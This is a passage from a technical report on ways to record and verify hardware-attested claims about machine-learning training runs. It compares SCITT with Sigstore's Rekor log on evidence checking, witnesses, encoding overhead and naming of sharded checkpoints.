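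The halving is relative to their unoptimised version, and they plan more extensive benchmarks. These preliminary figures suggest that writing and logging a signed record of a training run adds little overhead. The prototype had no GPU attestation, so the figures don't establish the overhead for a large model on attested GPUs.

Atlas also assumes that the log is run honestly and that the transparency service keeps accurate reference values. Its threat model covers cloud providers, model hubs and model producers, but excludes physical attacks on the hardware, so it only partly covers a lab that trains in its own building.

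Atlas is a useful precedent for the layering argument. It uses Rekor, Sigstore's log software, to store records in C2PA, a format from the media industry. The records are signed with a TEE's key and don't use in-toto. But Spoczynski and colleagues had to change Rekor to do this. They also used a JSON Web Token for some of the TEE's claims and the Confidential Containers project's format for others, so a verifier has to handle several formats besides C2PA.

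### Hardware quotes as the container

Other researchers have put the claim in the hardware's signed report instead of a separate envelope. *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) runs training inside an SGX enclave and uses the resulting quotes to support "ML property cards", its name for model cards, datasheets and similar documents, which it puts in its own format. Its proof of training ties a model to its dataset, architecture and training configuration. A verifier relies on Intel for the quote, and on trusted certifiers for facts the hardware can't measure, such as where a dataset came from.

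Three of the same researchers took part in a successor for language models. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, ran it in a TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100. This is close to lab.example's fine-tuning run, but with one GPU instead of eight. For fine-tuning, PAL\*M measures:

- the finished model and the base model
- the tokenizer, which splits text into units for the model
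- the training configuration and the type of optimisation
- the dataset and any adapter, a small add-on to the model's weights
- the GPU's attestation token

PAL\*M's software combines the measurements with the operation's name and a challenge from whoever requested the run, then puts the result in the free field of the TDX quote. This already binds the claim directly to the hardware report, which the previous section described as a way to avoid the TEE's key.

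Datasets that don't fit in protected memory are a problem for this design. They stay on a disk that the host controls, and the training program reads records from it in random order. If the software hashed the whole file before the run, the host could swap records afterwards. If it hashed the records one after another as it read them, the digest would depend on the random order. Chantasantitam and colleagues use a multiset hash, which multiplies one value per record:

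MSH = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n)

Here dᵢ is the record at position i, and h turns a record and its position into an element of a large finite field. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so a shuffled run over the same records produces the same value. Including the position is meant to catch a host that returns record 2 when the program requests record 1.

The resulting value doesn't match the dataset's ordinary SHA-256 digest, which a reader of an in-toto statement would probably have. PAL\*M therefore offers a separate attestation that both values came from the same data. A lab that used in-toto could publish this attestation as another statement.

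Chantasantitam and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters and report overhead below 11% for common operations. The overhead can be much higher for large datasets on disk. Computing the distribution of an attribute across BookCorpus, a collection of novels, took 577 minutes with the multiset hash and 332 minutes without measurement. When the dataset fitted in memory, measuring it added only a few seconds. Training does far more computation per record, so hashing takes up a smaller share of its running time.

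A quote is a compact container and needs no extra signature, but it identifies a machine and its code, not lab.example, and it has no log entry. Chantasantitam and colleagues mention a transparency log as one way to publish the result and leave that step to the party that requested the run. That party could put the quote and its supporting values in a SCITT payload or refer to them as SCAI evidence.

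### Formats in the training prototypes

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) assumes that large models are too big to train inside a TEE. Its system, AFTUNE, runs fine-tuning at full speed on ordinary accelerators and records cryptographic commitments as it goes. It then uses TEEs on ordinary processors only for lightweight checks. The objection about size is fair for the largest models, but PAL\*M's results show that a single attested GPU is enough to fine-tune a model with 8 billion parameters.

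| Work | Hardware behind the record | Form of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Duddu and colleagues | SGX | Quote and certificates, presented as a property card |
| VerifiableFL | SEV-SNP | A hardware-signed record for each step |
| Spoczynski and colleagues | TDX | C2PA manifest in a modified Rekor |
| Gan and Ghodsi | None | in-toto statement in DSSE and a Sigstore bundle |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | TDX and H100 | TDX quote with a GPU token |
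| *Trusting What You Cannot See* | TEEs on ordinary processors | Commitments recorded during fine-tuning |

Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry is the only system in the table that uses the full in-toto and Sigstore format, but no TEE backs its signatures. Sentry copies the private signing key into ordinary GPU memory. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the model provider's machine is secure, and suggest that GPU enclaves could relax that assumption.

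Laminator, VerifiableFL, Atlas and PAL\*M all tie a training record to a TEE, but none of them uses a SCITT signed statement or an in-toto statement. This is probably because the researchers were testing whether hardware could attest to training with tolerable overhead, and a quote or a custom record was enough for that. The prototypes are good evidence that the claims are feasible, but weak evidence about which envelope outsiders would find easiest to use.

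### The cost of more parsers and keys

A security engineer could object that combining formats doubles the work for the relying party. An attacker could also feed malformed input to any of the parsers or steal any of the trusted keys. The added work and risk depend on what the lab combines. In all the versions below, the relying party must also handle certificates, a TDX quote and GPU reports, and trust Intel and NVIDIA.

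| Version | Parsers for the claim | Other parties to trust |
|---|---|---|
| in-toto in COSE, logged with SCITT | COSE and JSON | Lab's certificate authority, transparency service |
| in-toto in DSSE, logged with Sigstore | JSON | Fulcio, Rekor, timestamp authority |
| Both | COSE and JSON | All five |

Putting an in-toto statement inside a COSE envelope adds very little complexity. COSE replaces DSSE, so the number of envelopes stays the same. The reader needs a parser for the payload either way, and the invented payload in the earlier SCITT example was also JSON. Complexity is a stronger objection when a lab signs and logs everything twice, because the number of trusted parties then grows to five.

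However, a reader doesn't have to check both versions. A company that already uses Sigstore could check the Sigstore bundle and leave the SCITT copy to a regulator, just as SCITT lets a reader rely on one receipt and ignore the others. The lab would then do most of the extra work, because it has to produce both copies and keep them consistent.

The reader's rule for accepting claims matters more than the number of formats. Suppose each of two routes had a 1% chance of being compromised, independently of the other. Accepting a claim through either route would expose the reader about 2% of the time, because an attacker could use whichever route was weaker. Requiring both would reduce the exposure to 0.01%, but the reader would then reject genuine claims whenever one route was out of service. In practice, the routes are not independent, because both versions of the claim rely on the same TEE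 and a broken processor would defeat them together.

Mixed formats also make a plain "valid" result from a verification tool harder to interpret. Birkholz and colleagues note that tools may report the issuer's signature, the receipt and the validity period separately. A tool for training claims would also need to report the result of appraising the hardware evidence and whether the two copies of the checkpoint's digest match.

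## Whether checking a claim before logging it adds assurance

A SCITT service may appraise the hardware evidence in a training claim before logging the claim, and can refuse a claim that fails. Rekor, Sigstore's log, records the claim without receiving the evidence and leaves the appraisal to readers. Checking before logging helps most readers, because they can't appraise a TDX quote themselves. But the check finds only faults that are visible at registration, and a separate verifier could give those readers nearly the same help.

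### What each log checks

Rekor checks that a signature matches the entry it came with. Clients at first sent Rekor v2 the whole DSSE envelope, but they now send a digest of the signed bytes with the signature and the certificate or key. The log's operators therefore couldn't appraise a TDX quote even if they added the code to do so. Chainguard's *An Introduction to Rekor* compares the log to a bulletin board open to everyone, where readers decide for themselves what to believe.

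Rekor accepts certificates from private authorities, so an impostor could issue a certificate in lab.example's name and log a signature with it. Readers who require a Fulcio certificate would reject that signature, but a program that watches the log for lab.example's name would raise a false alarm. Trail of Bits, a security firm, reports in *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) that it added a filter for such cases to Sigstore's monitoring tool.

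Sigstore does make one check before signing, since Fulcio issues a certificate only after the signer logs in. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a valid keyless signature shows that somebody logged in under that identity at that time. It doesn't show that the person should have had access to the account or that the signed content is any good. If lab.example's identity provider appraised the TEE's quote before issuing a token, as an earlier section suggested, Sigstore would also have a hardware check before logging, but it wouldn't require the provider to publish its rules.

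A SCITT service must authenticate the issuer, but its duties towards the payload are less clear. Birkholz and colleagues define a registration policy as a test of the envelope's headers and metadata, and they call the statement opaque to the service. Yet their registration steps also allow a service to validate payloads of particular content types. A service for training claims would use that permission to check five things:

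1. The TDX quote chains to Intel and the GPU reports chain to NVIDIA.
2. The free field in the quote contains the hash of the key that signed the statement.
3. The measurements match an approved training image.
4. No firmware version in the evidence has a known flaw.
5. The GPU reports come from the GPUs attached to that virtual machine.

The service can't do any of this if the lab encrypts the payload or submits only its hash. The approach also works outside SCITT, as the Atlas prototype added a check of attestation measurements to its own copy of Rekor.

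The service's checks add little for a reader who repeats all five. They mainly help readers who check only the receipt, which RFC 9943 permits. Those readers rely on the service to verify the claim, so they won't catch its mistakes.

### Three faulty claims from the fine-tuning run

In the forgery described earlier, lab.example trains on an ordinary server and attaches a genuine TDX quote from another run. Rekor would log the claim because the signature is valid, and so would a SCITT service that does only the compulsory checks. A service that appraises evidence would refuse the claim because the quote's free field contains the hash of a different key. A careful reader who downloads the model would find the same mismatch in the Rekor version, but a reader whose software skips that comparison might never find it.

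RFC 9943 doesn't require a SCITT service to log the statements it refuses, so a lab could submit a forged claim, have it refused, and leave no public trace. The lab could also test the forgery privately first, since the service's policy has to be available to everyone who relies on the service. If the lab had published the same claim through Sigstore, anyone who kept the bundle would have the forged claim with the lab's signature and a matching log entry. A service for training claims could refuse a forgery and still leave a public record of the attempt by logging its refusals.

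In a second case, the lab adds an administrator login to its training image and runs the altered image in a real TDX machine. Every signature is genuine and the key matches the quote. Only the measurement is wrong, so whoever checks the claim needs a list of approved measurements. A service with this list refuses to log the claim. Rekor logs it, but a reader with the list can reject it later. A reader who confirms only that the quote came from real Intel hardware will accept it.

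Under a delegation policy, the lab writes the list of approved images, so it could approve the altered image first. The only trace left for an auditor to find would be a signed record of the change. The refusal would provide more assurance if a regulator or an independent reviewer wrote the list.

In the third case, the problem emerges only after registration, so no check at registration can catch it. The lab registers an honest claim in March, with evidence that satisfies every rule. In June, Intel announces a serious flaw in the firmware version recorded in the quote. The receipt still verifies in July, because it proves only that the claim passed the service's checks at registration. A reader who relies on the receipt will keep accepting the claim, but one who has the quote can appraise it again against the new list of flawed versions and decide whether the claim is still good enough.

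| Fault | Rekor | SCITT with compulsory checks only | SCITT with evidence appraisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote from another run | Logged; a reader can find it on download | Logged; a reader can find it on download | Refused at registration |
| Genuine quote, unapproved image | Logged; a reader with the approved list can find it | Logged; a reader with the approved list can find it | Refused at registration if the service has the list |
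| Firmware flaw announced later | A reader can find it after the announcement | A reader can find it after the announcement | A reader can find it after the announcement |

### Evidence that goes stale after registration

A service can tighten its policy, but the new policy applies only to new registrations. A correction appears in the log only if the lab is willing to announce that its own claim has weakened. Others can issue warnings, but only readers who search for them will see them.

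The expiring claims that Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues proposed suit a running service, whose TEE can produce new evidence every week. A training TEE can't do this after training ends because its virtual machine and key are gone. To renew a claim about training, the lab or an outside verifier would have to appraise the stored evidence again and sign a new attestation result.

Renewing receipts regularly might work better. RFC 9943 allows the validity period and other claims in a receipt to change each time the service produces one, so a service could issue receipts that last a month and appraise the old evidence again at each renewal. It could put the latest result in the new receipt, for instance "logged in March, firmware now known to be flawed". It couldn't refuse to renew a bad claim, because the standard requires a service to be able to provide a receipt for everything it has registered.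 Somebody would have to standardise a field for the result, and readers would have to reject expired receipts.

The date in the log is also useful even if nobody checks the evidence. Suppose the June flaw lets attackers extract a processor's attestation key. Anyone with that key can then forge a quote for a training run that supposedly took place in March, but they can't insert the forged claim into the March part of an honest log. A trustworthy March date therefore rules out forgery by attackers who learned of the flaw in June or later, but not by a lab that already knew about it in March.

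In Rekor v1, the log itself signs that date, and Sigstore warns that an attacker who controls the server could produce false timestamps. In Rekor v2, a separate authority supplies the timestamp, so an attacker would have to compromise that authority as well. SCITT receipts don't have to include a timestamp. When the concern is stale evidence, a log with few checks and a reliable date may be more useful than one with strict checks and no reliable date.

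### When readers do the checking

The argument for Rekor assumes that readers' tools work, and two flaws from 2026 suggest some caution. Vulners' *BIT-COSIGN-2026-22703 Cosign verification accepts any valid Rekor entry under certain conditions* describes one. An attacker could build a bundle that Cosign accepted even though its Rekor entry belonged to something else, which made the log proof worthless. Cosign's developers fixed this in versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4, but older copies still have the flaw.

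A faulty check in a logging service affects all of its users at once, but the operator can fix it in one place. An auditor can then replay the log with the corrected check and list the entries the service should have rejected. This is an advantage of central checking, but it depends on the service having kept the evidence, which RFC 9943 requires for any check the service's policy defines.

Trail of Bits also stress that a Rekor entry isn't trustworthy by default, and that most of the security benefit is lost if nobody monitors the log. Monitoring hasn't been practical for some signers. NVIDIA wanted to watch Rekor v1 for misuse of the identity it uses to sign releases of its AICR tool. Rekor v1 has no search for that kind of identity, so NVIDIA's engineers would have had to read the whole log, which grew about 50 times faster than they could scan it. Rekor v2 serves entries in blocks of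 256, which made the scan about a hundred times faster, enough to keep up.

Most signers don't have that benefit yet. Sigstore dropped its plan to make v2 the default on its public service and is keeping v1 "for the foreseeable future", partly because the move to quantum-resistant signatures will disrupt client software anyway. A lab that signs from a training TEE should opt in to v2 if it wants to watch for impostors. Even then, a monitor gets only a digest, a signature and a certificate from the log. It can detect that somebody else has signed in lab.example's name, but not that the quote in lab.example's own claim is forged.

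### IOActive's review of Microsoft's service

Adding evidence checks to a log adds code that can be wrong. IOActive examined the software behind Microsoft's Signing Transparency from 28 April to 13 June 2025. Its consultants read the source of scitt-ccf-ledger and of CCF, the framework that ledger runs on, and tested a live copy in Azure. They also had the service process 100,000 damaged messages, each made by flipping one to four random bits in a valid COSE message.

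They called the security of the software robust and reported four findings. Three were informational:

- A script downloaded TLA+, a tool for checking designs mathematically, without verifying the file. The production build doesn't use it.
- QuickJS, the engine that runs policy scripts, has a known flaw that lets a script run operating-system commands. CCF's version leaves out the functions concerned, and the consultants confirmed that a policy script couldn't reach them.
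- Public interfaces revealed internal details such as network addresses, which would help only an attacker who was already inside.

The fourth was a medium-risk error that matters for training claims mainly because it was in the function that verifies AMD attestation reports. The function copies each field of a report into an object that scripts can read. Two of the fields, the author key digest and the report identifier, received leftover data from a third, apparently because a programmer had copied and pasted a block of code without changing all the names. A policy that tested either field would have tested the wrong value. Microsoft fixed the error and IOActive confirmed the fix.

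The one finding with a security impact was in the kind of code a service needs to check hardware evidence. One typing error is weak evidence about how often such code fails. But a service for the fine-tuning run would need equivalent code for TDX quotes and NVIDIA reports, and a mistake there could lead everyone who relies on the receipt alone to accept bad claims.

IOActive's review didn't assess the hardware, the production deployment or the bootstrap (the process that gives a new service its first code, secrets and users). The consultants warned that someone who started a service with a compromised TEE and compromised software could later make malicious changes that looked properly recorded. They relied on write-once storage to protect the ledger physically. They praised the formal specifications of CCF's consensus algorithms but didn't verify them.

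They also left the signed payload out of their tests, which was reasonable because the service they were reviewing accepts arbitrary content there. But a training claim would carry the quote and the GPU reports in its payload, so the review provides no assurance about a service that parses them.

### One hardware flaw and two TEEs

Microsoft's ledger runs in a TEE so that readers don't have to trust its operator to apply the policy. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues acknowledge that the ledger is therefore exposed to the same attacks as other TEEs. A compromised ledger could register claims that break its policy and issue receipts for claims it never logged.

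Their answer is the replay audit described earlier. Here it also covers the ledger's own code releases, because the ledger records those too. The cloud provider could block access to the ledger, so they suggest keeping copies of it in places that other parties control.

Replaying a registration doesn't help if the flaw is in the hardware behind the training claim. Suppose an attacker has an Intel attestation key and forges a quote that names the approved image. The quote chains to Intel, so the service accepts it, and so does an auditor who replays the registration, because both do the same calculation with the same certificates. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues recommend restrictive rules about processors and firmware, but these would help only if they excluded the affected hardware.

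Academic researchers published several such attacks on current Intel and AMD TEEs in 2025, and more in 2026. Some used inexpensive equipment attached to the memory bus, and some recovered the keys that sign attestation reports. These physical attacks require access to the machine, which its owner always has but an outside hacker rarely does.

How much a hardware flaw damages the combined system depends on which processors the training server and the ledger use, and on who has physical access to them. The fine-tuning run uses Intel's TDX, while Microsoft's ledger uses AMD's SEV-SNP. A flaw in Intel's design alone would allow forged claims into a log that is itself sound. A flaw in AMD's design alone would make the receipts suspect, but a reader could still appraise the Intel quote. A memory-bus attack might work on both designs, but a lab that trains in its own building can attach equipment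 only to its own server and would need help inside Microsoft to reach the ledger.

If a cloud company trains a model on its own machines and registers the claim with a ledger it also hosts, it has physical access to both TEEs, so neither is much of a check on the other. It is therefore better for a different company to host the ledger, and running it on a different make of processor would also help.

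### Witnesses that co-sign the log

Other organisations can also protect a log, in place of a TEE, by running witnesses. A witness is a small independent server that follows one or more logs. Whenever a log has a new root, it sends the witness the root and a consistency proof. The witness checks that the new log extends the last version it saw, then signs the root. A reader accepts an inclusion proof only if enough witnesses have signed the root it leads to, so the operator cannot show different logs to different readers without help from witnesses.

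How much help it needs depends on the threshold. Suppose readers require signatures from k of n witnesses. Two versions of the log need 2k signatures between them. An honest witness signs only one version, while a dishonest one can sign both, so with d dishonest witnesses the operator can collect at most n + d. It therefore succeeds only if

d ≥ 2k − n

With five witnesses and a threshold of three, the operator needs only one dishonest witness. Raising the threshold to four increases that number to three, but readers can then tolerate only one witness being offline.

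Sigsum (2022), a signature log built around witnesses, claims security even if an attacker controls the signer's key, the log's key and some of the witnesses. It relies on the operator only to be available when somebody logs an entry. Sigstore instead relies on several monitors to read the whole log and compare what they see. Monitors can expose a fork in the log after it happens, but readers who require witness signatures never accept the fork.

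Witnesses don't check the content of entries, so all three faulty claims above would get every signature they needed. Witnessing therefore replaces only part of what Microsoft's TEE does. It protects the log's history, but someone else has to appraise the evidence.

transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* notes that misuse of a witness's key is hard to detect because witnesses keep no history of what they have signed. It describes a prototype that runs a witness in an AMD-based TEE on Google's cloud, which means trusting AMD and Google more than the witness's operator. If the log and all of a reader's witnesses ran in AMD-based TEEs, one flaw in AMD's design could undermine both the log and its witnesses. Choosing witnesses that don't all depend on AMD would avoid this.

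Rekor v2 supports witnessing, but its use is less certain. When v2 became generally available in October 2025, Sigstore said that witnessing would follow soon, and its *Releases* page lists it as enabled in version 2.0.1, dated 10 November. The program can therefore collect witness signatures, but this doesn't show that independent organisations sign the public log's roots or that clients reject roots without those signatures. The network of witnesses was also still forming. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* page lists working testing and staging witnesses and a production witness under construction, and Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns users to expect bugs.

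SCITT can also spread trust by letting one statement hold receipts from several services. If each service appraised the evidence with its own code, a bad clacould collect every receipt only if all of their code contained a mistake like the one IOActive found. Readers' software would have to count separate services, not just receipts. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834* describes an error in sigstore-go, a Sigstore library, that let a single compromised log satisfy a rule requiring several, because the library counted entries instead of separate logs. Version 1.2.0 fixed it.

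### A test of the two designs

Nobody appears to have compared the two approaches on training claims. Comparing a strict SCITT service with plain Rekor would be unfair, because only the SCITT service includes a verifier. A better test would use the same verifier software in both setups. The SCITT service would run it before logging the claim. For the Sigstore setup, an independent verifier would run it, sign the attestation result as an in-toto statement, and log that through Sigstore next to the training claim.

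The testers would submit a mix of genuine claims and faulty claims of the first two kinds, then announce a firmware flaw halfway through the test. They would count how many bad claims ordinary users accepted, how many good ones the system refused, and how long users kept accepting claims after the announcement. If users in the Sigstore arm often forgot to require the attestation result, that would favour requiring the check before issuing a receipt. If they remembered, and users in the SCITT arm kept trusting old receipts after the firmware announcement, it would be better to keep the verifier separate from the log.

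## Whether encoding, size and naming of the checkpoint favour one envelope

The size of hardware evidence could affect which envelope a lab picks, because a SCITT service that appraises the evidence has to receive all of it, while Rekor v2 needs only a digest. COSE is more compact because it can hold binary data directly, whereas an in-toto statement in DSSE converts that data to text twice. But the difference is less than 100 KB for one eight-GPU server, and a lab can avoid it by signing a digest of the evidence. How each system names a checkpoint matters more to someone who has just downloaded one, and in-toto has the better naming rule.

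### The formats that the hardware produces

The evidence from the fine-tuning run is a TDX quote and eight GPU reports. The documentation for Intel's quoting library defines the quote as a binary structure with a 48-byte header and a 584-byte body, which holds the measurements and the 64-byte free field. The signatures, a report on the program that signed the quote, and a chain of three certificates follow the body. The fixed fields add up to 1,226 bytes. Intel gives no length for the certificates, but 5,000 bytes is a reasonable allowance for the whole quote.

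AMD's SEV-SNP report is also binary and is 1,184 bytes long. Google's *abi.go*, part of a library for reading these reports, uses the same figure. The report contains no certificates, so a lab would have to supply them separately.

The available GPU figures are upper limits. The structure in NVIDIA's *cuda.bindings.nvml.ConfComputeGpuAttestationReport* reserves 8,192 bytes for a report, and NVIDIA's *cuda.bindings.nvml.ConfComputeGpuCertificate* reserves 5,120 bytes for its certificate chain. The real data may be much shorter. Gu and colleagues describe each of the report's 64 records as a digest with a little metadata. If the digests are 48 bytes long, like those in Intel's quote, they total about 3 KB.

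The services that verify this evidence often convert it first. Intel's Trust Authority service appraises a TDX machine and up to eight NVIDIA GPUs in one request (Intel, 2026). The client software sends each GPU report and certificate chain as text inside a JSON document, whereas Google Cloud's equivalent accepts the raw bytes. Intel's service returns its attestation result as a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed JSON document. In Intel's sample, the claims about one GPU take up about 2,000 characters without whitespace and include the driver version, the firmware version and whether the measurements matched.

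| Item | Format | Size |
|---|---|---|
| TDX quote | Binary | About 5,000 bytes, most of it certificates |
| SEV-SNP report | Binary | 1,184 bytes, without certificates |
| NVIDIA GPU report | Binary | Up to 8,192 bytes |
| Certificate chain for one GPU | Separate from the report | Up to 5,120 bytes |
| Intel's attestation result | JWT | About 2,000 characters of claims per GPU |

### Attestation tokens and COSE

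The IETF's own attestation formats use COSE, which arguably makes it the natural envelope for hardware evidence. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, defines the main one, a signed set of claims about a device. A token can be encoded in CBOR, as a CBOR Web Token signed with COSE, or in JSON, as a JWT signed with JOSE, COSE's JSON counterpart. A device can send a token as evidence, and a verifier can use one for its result. Tokens can also contain other tokens, so a server's token could hold one for each GPU.

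Some hardware makers are moving towards the CBOR version. The Open Compute Project, in which data-center operators and manufacturers share hardware designs, has published a profile for device evidence, the *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token*. It puts the measurements in a CBOR Web Token and signs the token with COSE_Sign1.

An Entity Attestation Token (EAT) signed with COSE_Sign1 usually can't be registered with SCITT as it is, although SCITT uses the same format. SCITT requires an issuer and a subject under label 15 in the protected header. A CBOR Web Token normally keeps its claims in the payload, and EAT makes no claim compulsory. Nobody can add the missing values after signing, because the signature covers the protected header. The lab would have to put the token in the payload of a second COSE envelope. The IETF's *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Media Types* (2025) defines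 content types that the outer header can use. The second envelope adds a few hundred bytes and one more signature to check.

The token also describes the wrong thing for a training claim, which is about a checkpoint. Lundblade and colleagues designed EAT for claims about devices and their software, and its main identifier works like a serial number. If a lab simply copied that identifier into the SCITT subject, someone searching for the model would not find the statement.

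Software in the TEE could avoid the wrapper by writing the training claim as an EAT. It would put the issuer and subject in the protected header, and the checkpoint's digest and the TDX quote in separate custom claims. That single message could be both an attestation token and a SCITT signed statement. However, somebody would first have to define the custom claims, and a policy engine that reads in-toto couldn't use the message.

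COSE has no advantage for lab.example's run, because the quote and the GPU reports are in the vendors' own binary formats and Intel's verification service returns JSON.

The case for COSE is stronger for reference values, the approved measurements that a verifier compares with the evidence. The IETF is developing a CBOR format for them, CoRIM, whose signed form uses COSE. Version 12 of the working-group draft, *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), was published on 1 November 2026 and was then in the working group's last call for comments, so it was not yet a standard. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the company already shares reference measurements for switches and network adapters in this form. For GPUs, Intel describes a separate NVIDIA service that supplies the approved values. A SCITT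 log could hold signed CoRIM files once their headers named an issuer and a subject, but this would mostly help whoever runs the verifier, and the training claim could still use either envelope.

### How much the encoding adds

JSON can't hold raw binary data, so software converts it to base64, which writes every three bytes as four characters. If lab.example embeds n bytes of evidence in an in-toto statement, they take up

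4/3 × n ≈ 1.33n

A DSSE envelope is itself a JSON document, and Tekton's *OCI Storage Encoding Format* notes that it stores its payload in base64. The evidence therefore goes through the conversion again:

4/3 × 4/3 × n = 16/9 × n ≈ 1.78n

If the same in-toto statement goes into a COSE envelope, the evidence stays at 1.33n, because COSE holds the JSON text unchanged. A CBOR payload can hold the original bytes, so the evidence takes about n. A SHA-256 digest of the evidence file takes 32 bytes (64 hexadecimal characters in JSON), however large the file is.

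For one server with full GPU buffers,

n = 5,000 + 8 × (8,192 + 5,120) = 111,496 bytes

A larger training run needs evidence from every server. The table counts only this evidence, assuming each server has its own quote and eight GPUs.

| Form of the evidence | 1 server | 16 servers | 1,024 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBOR payload in COSE | 111 KB | 1.8 MB | 114 MB |
| in-toto statement in COSE | 149 KB | 2.4 MB | 152 MB |
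| in-toto statement in DSSE | 198 KB | 3.2 MB | 203 MB |
| SHA-256 digest of one evidence file | 32 bytes | 32 bytes | 32 bytes |

The encoding overhead could easily be larger than this, because the JSON that Intel's client sends to the verification service already contains base64. If lab.example saved that document and embedded it unchanged in an in-toto statement, the GPU data would be base64-encoded three times and grow to about 2.37 times its original size. Decoding the base64 before embedding the data would avoid this. The lab could also leave out duplicate certificates, because the chains for eight identical GPUs should have some in common.

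The extra bytes make almost no difference to someone downloading a model. Even 203 MB is about 0.15% of a 140 GB checkpoint, and a run on 1,024 servers would probably produce a larger checkpoint. The extra bytes matter mainly to services that have to receive every claim and may limit its size.

Attestation results are smaller than raw evidence. At 2,000 characters per GPU, the claims about eight GPUs take up 16 KB. The JWT's base64 encoding raises that to about 21 KB, and DSSE, which applies base64 again, raises it to about 28 KB. The TDX claims would add some more. But a reader who has only the result has to trust the verifier that issued it. The reader could still use the firmware versions in the result to spot one later found to be flawed, so a lab could reasonably embed the result and publish the raw evidence next to it.

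### Rekor's 100 KB limit

Sigstore's *Rekor* (2026), the README for Rekor v1, gives a 100 KB limit for attestations on the public log and tells users with larger files to run their own copy. By the figures above, evidence from a single server could exceed that limit. Even if the GPUs filled only half of their buffers, the evidence would take up about 104 KB in DSSE.

It isn't clear what the limit covers. In *Add support for storing in-toto Attestations outside the log*, Lorenc gave Rekor a separate store for complete attestations, with a maximum size that the operator could set. In *switch to uploading DSSE types to rekor instead of intoto*, Callaway (2023) later changed Cosign to use an entry type that keeps only digests of the envelope and its payload. The limit may therefore have originally applied to what Rekor stored, although the README describes it as a limit on uploads.

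Rekor kept only digests, but clients still had to upload the whole envelope so that it could check the signature. In *Attestations require uploading entire payload to rekor*, jonjohnsonjr (2024) reported that the log had rejected a 130 MB attestation and asked for a way to submit a hash instead. The evidence from 1,024 servers would be about that size or larger. A lab that plans to use v1 with embedded evidence should test a full-sized envelope before the training run, because if the log rejects the real one, the TEE's key may already be gone.

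Rekor v2 largely removes the problem because its clients send a digest instead of the envelope, so the upload stays small whatever the statement contains. Sigstore lists Cosign and its libraries for Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust as compatible with v2, but warns that some may not yet have released support for hash-only entries. lab.example would also have to opt in to v2.

In the discussion that jonjohnsonjr started, one participant pointed out that when a log computes the hash from the envelope, it receives the attestation while the signer's certificate is valid. A log that receives only a hash cannot verify that a matching envelope exists. Another participant replied that the reader can compute the hash and compare it. The reader needs the bundle to do this.

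RFC 9943 sets no maximum size for statements. A SCITT issuer can also sign a hash, so both systems can log a claim about 1,024 servers in a small entry. But a SCITT service that appraises the evidence before registration needs the full evidence, which would be at least 114 MB at the buffer sizes above. The service could instead accept a signed result from a separate verifier if its policy listed the verifiers it trusted.

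### A list of digests or a subject string

So far, lab.example's checkpoint has been a single file. Developers usually split large checkpoints into several files, called shards. Suppose lab.example's has four. An in-toto statement can name all of them:

```
"subject": [
  { "name": "part-1", "digest": { "sha256": "<digest 1>" } },
  { "name": "part-2", "digest": { "sha256": "<digest 2>" } },
  { "name": "part-3", "digest": { "sha256": "<digest 3>" } },
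  { "name": "part-4", "digest": { "sha256": "<digest 4>" } }
]
```

A verifier hashes each downloaded file and looks for the digest in the list, so it can report which file failed.

The subject in a SCITT header might be the string `lab.example/models/tuned-1`. This string doesn't identify the bytes in the four files, so a verifier has to get the digests from the payload, which requires knowing its format. If the payload is an in-toto statement, the check is the same as before.

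The string is more useful for following a model over time. Suppose lab.example registers its training claim in March, then registers a correction in June after finding a mislabelled data file, and an outside auditor registers a scan of the model in July. If all three statements have the same subject, a reader can find them in one search. The reader should also check the issuer, because a stranger could register a statement under lab.example's model name if the service's policy allowed it.

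Readers can also group in-toto statements by digest, but Sigstore's log, Rekor, doesn't do this for them. A participant in the thread about large uploads explained that the developers had decided against making Rekor a search engine for every statement about an artifact. Readers therefore depend on a model hub or the lab to keep the statements together. SCITT doesn't guarantee a search function either, though Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a service alongside the log could provide lists of statements.

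### Checking a sharded checkpoint

An in-toto check that matches each shard separately can accept a mix of shards from different models. Suppose lab.example has published two models, tuned-1 and tuned-2, each with a valid training claim. A dishonest mirror operator offers three shards from tuned-1 and the last shard from tuned-2. A tool that looks for any trusted statement about each file will find one every time, even though nobody trained the combined model. To prevent this, the tool must require one statement to cover all the files. It should also check that every file in the statement is present, because a missing shard doesn't cause any match to fail.

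A SCITT subject can cover the complete set if the lab derives it from a file list:

1. Hash every file in the checkpoint.
2. Write one line per file, with its digest and path.
3. Sort the lines by path.
4. Hash the resulting text and use that digest as the subject.

The verifier repeats the steps on its download and compares the result with the subject in the header. Any change to a file's contents or path gives a different digest, as does any missing or extra file. The verifier can't tell which file caused the mismatch unless it also has the original list. A profile would have to specify the spacing and the sorting rule, and exclude the file that holds the signed statement from the list, because that file doesn't exist yet when the lab computes the subject.

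| Change to the download | in-toto, each file on its own | in-toto, one complete list | SCITT, digest of the file list |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shard altered | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| One shard missing | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| A shard from another attested model | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Names of two shards exchanged | Missed | Missed unless the tool compares names | Detected |

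An in-toto statement could use the same method, with the file list as its only subject. This would also save space, because a subject entry with a 32-character file name takes up about 130 bytes, or 175 in DSSE. Some large training jobs save one shard per GPU, and the names and digests of 600 shards would exceed 100 KB in DSSE before the lab added any evidence. However, a reader with a single shard could no longer match it directly to the statement.

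Using a digest as the SCITT subject makes it harder to follow a model across versions. Corrections and audits of the same weights would still share a subject, but retrained weights would get a new one. Someone watching the old subject wouldn't see the replacement unless lab.example registered a notice under the old subject pointing to the new one, which RFC 9943 permits.

The lab doesn't have to choose between a name and a digest, because SCITT allows extra values next to the issuer and subject. lab.example could use the model's name as the subject and put the file-list digest in a custom field of the protected header:

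```
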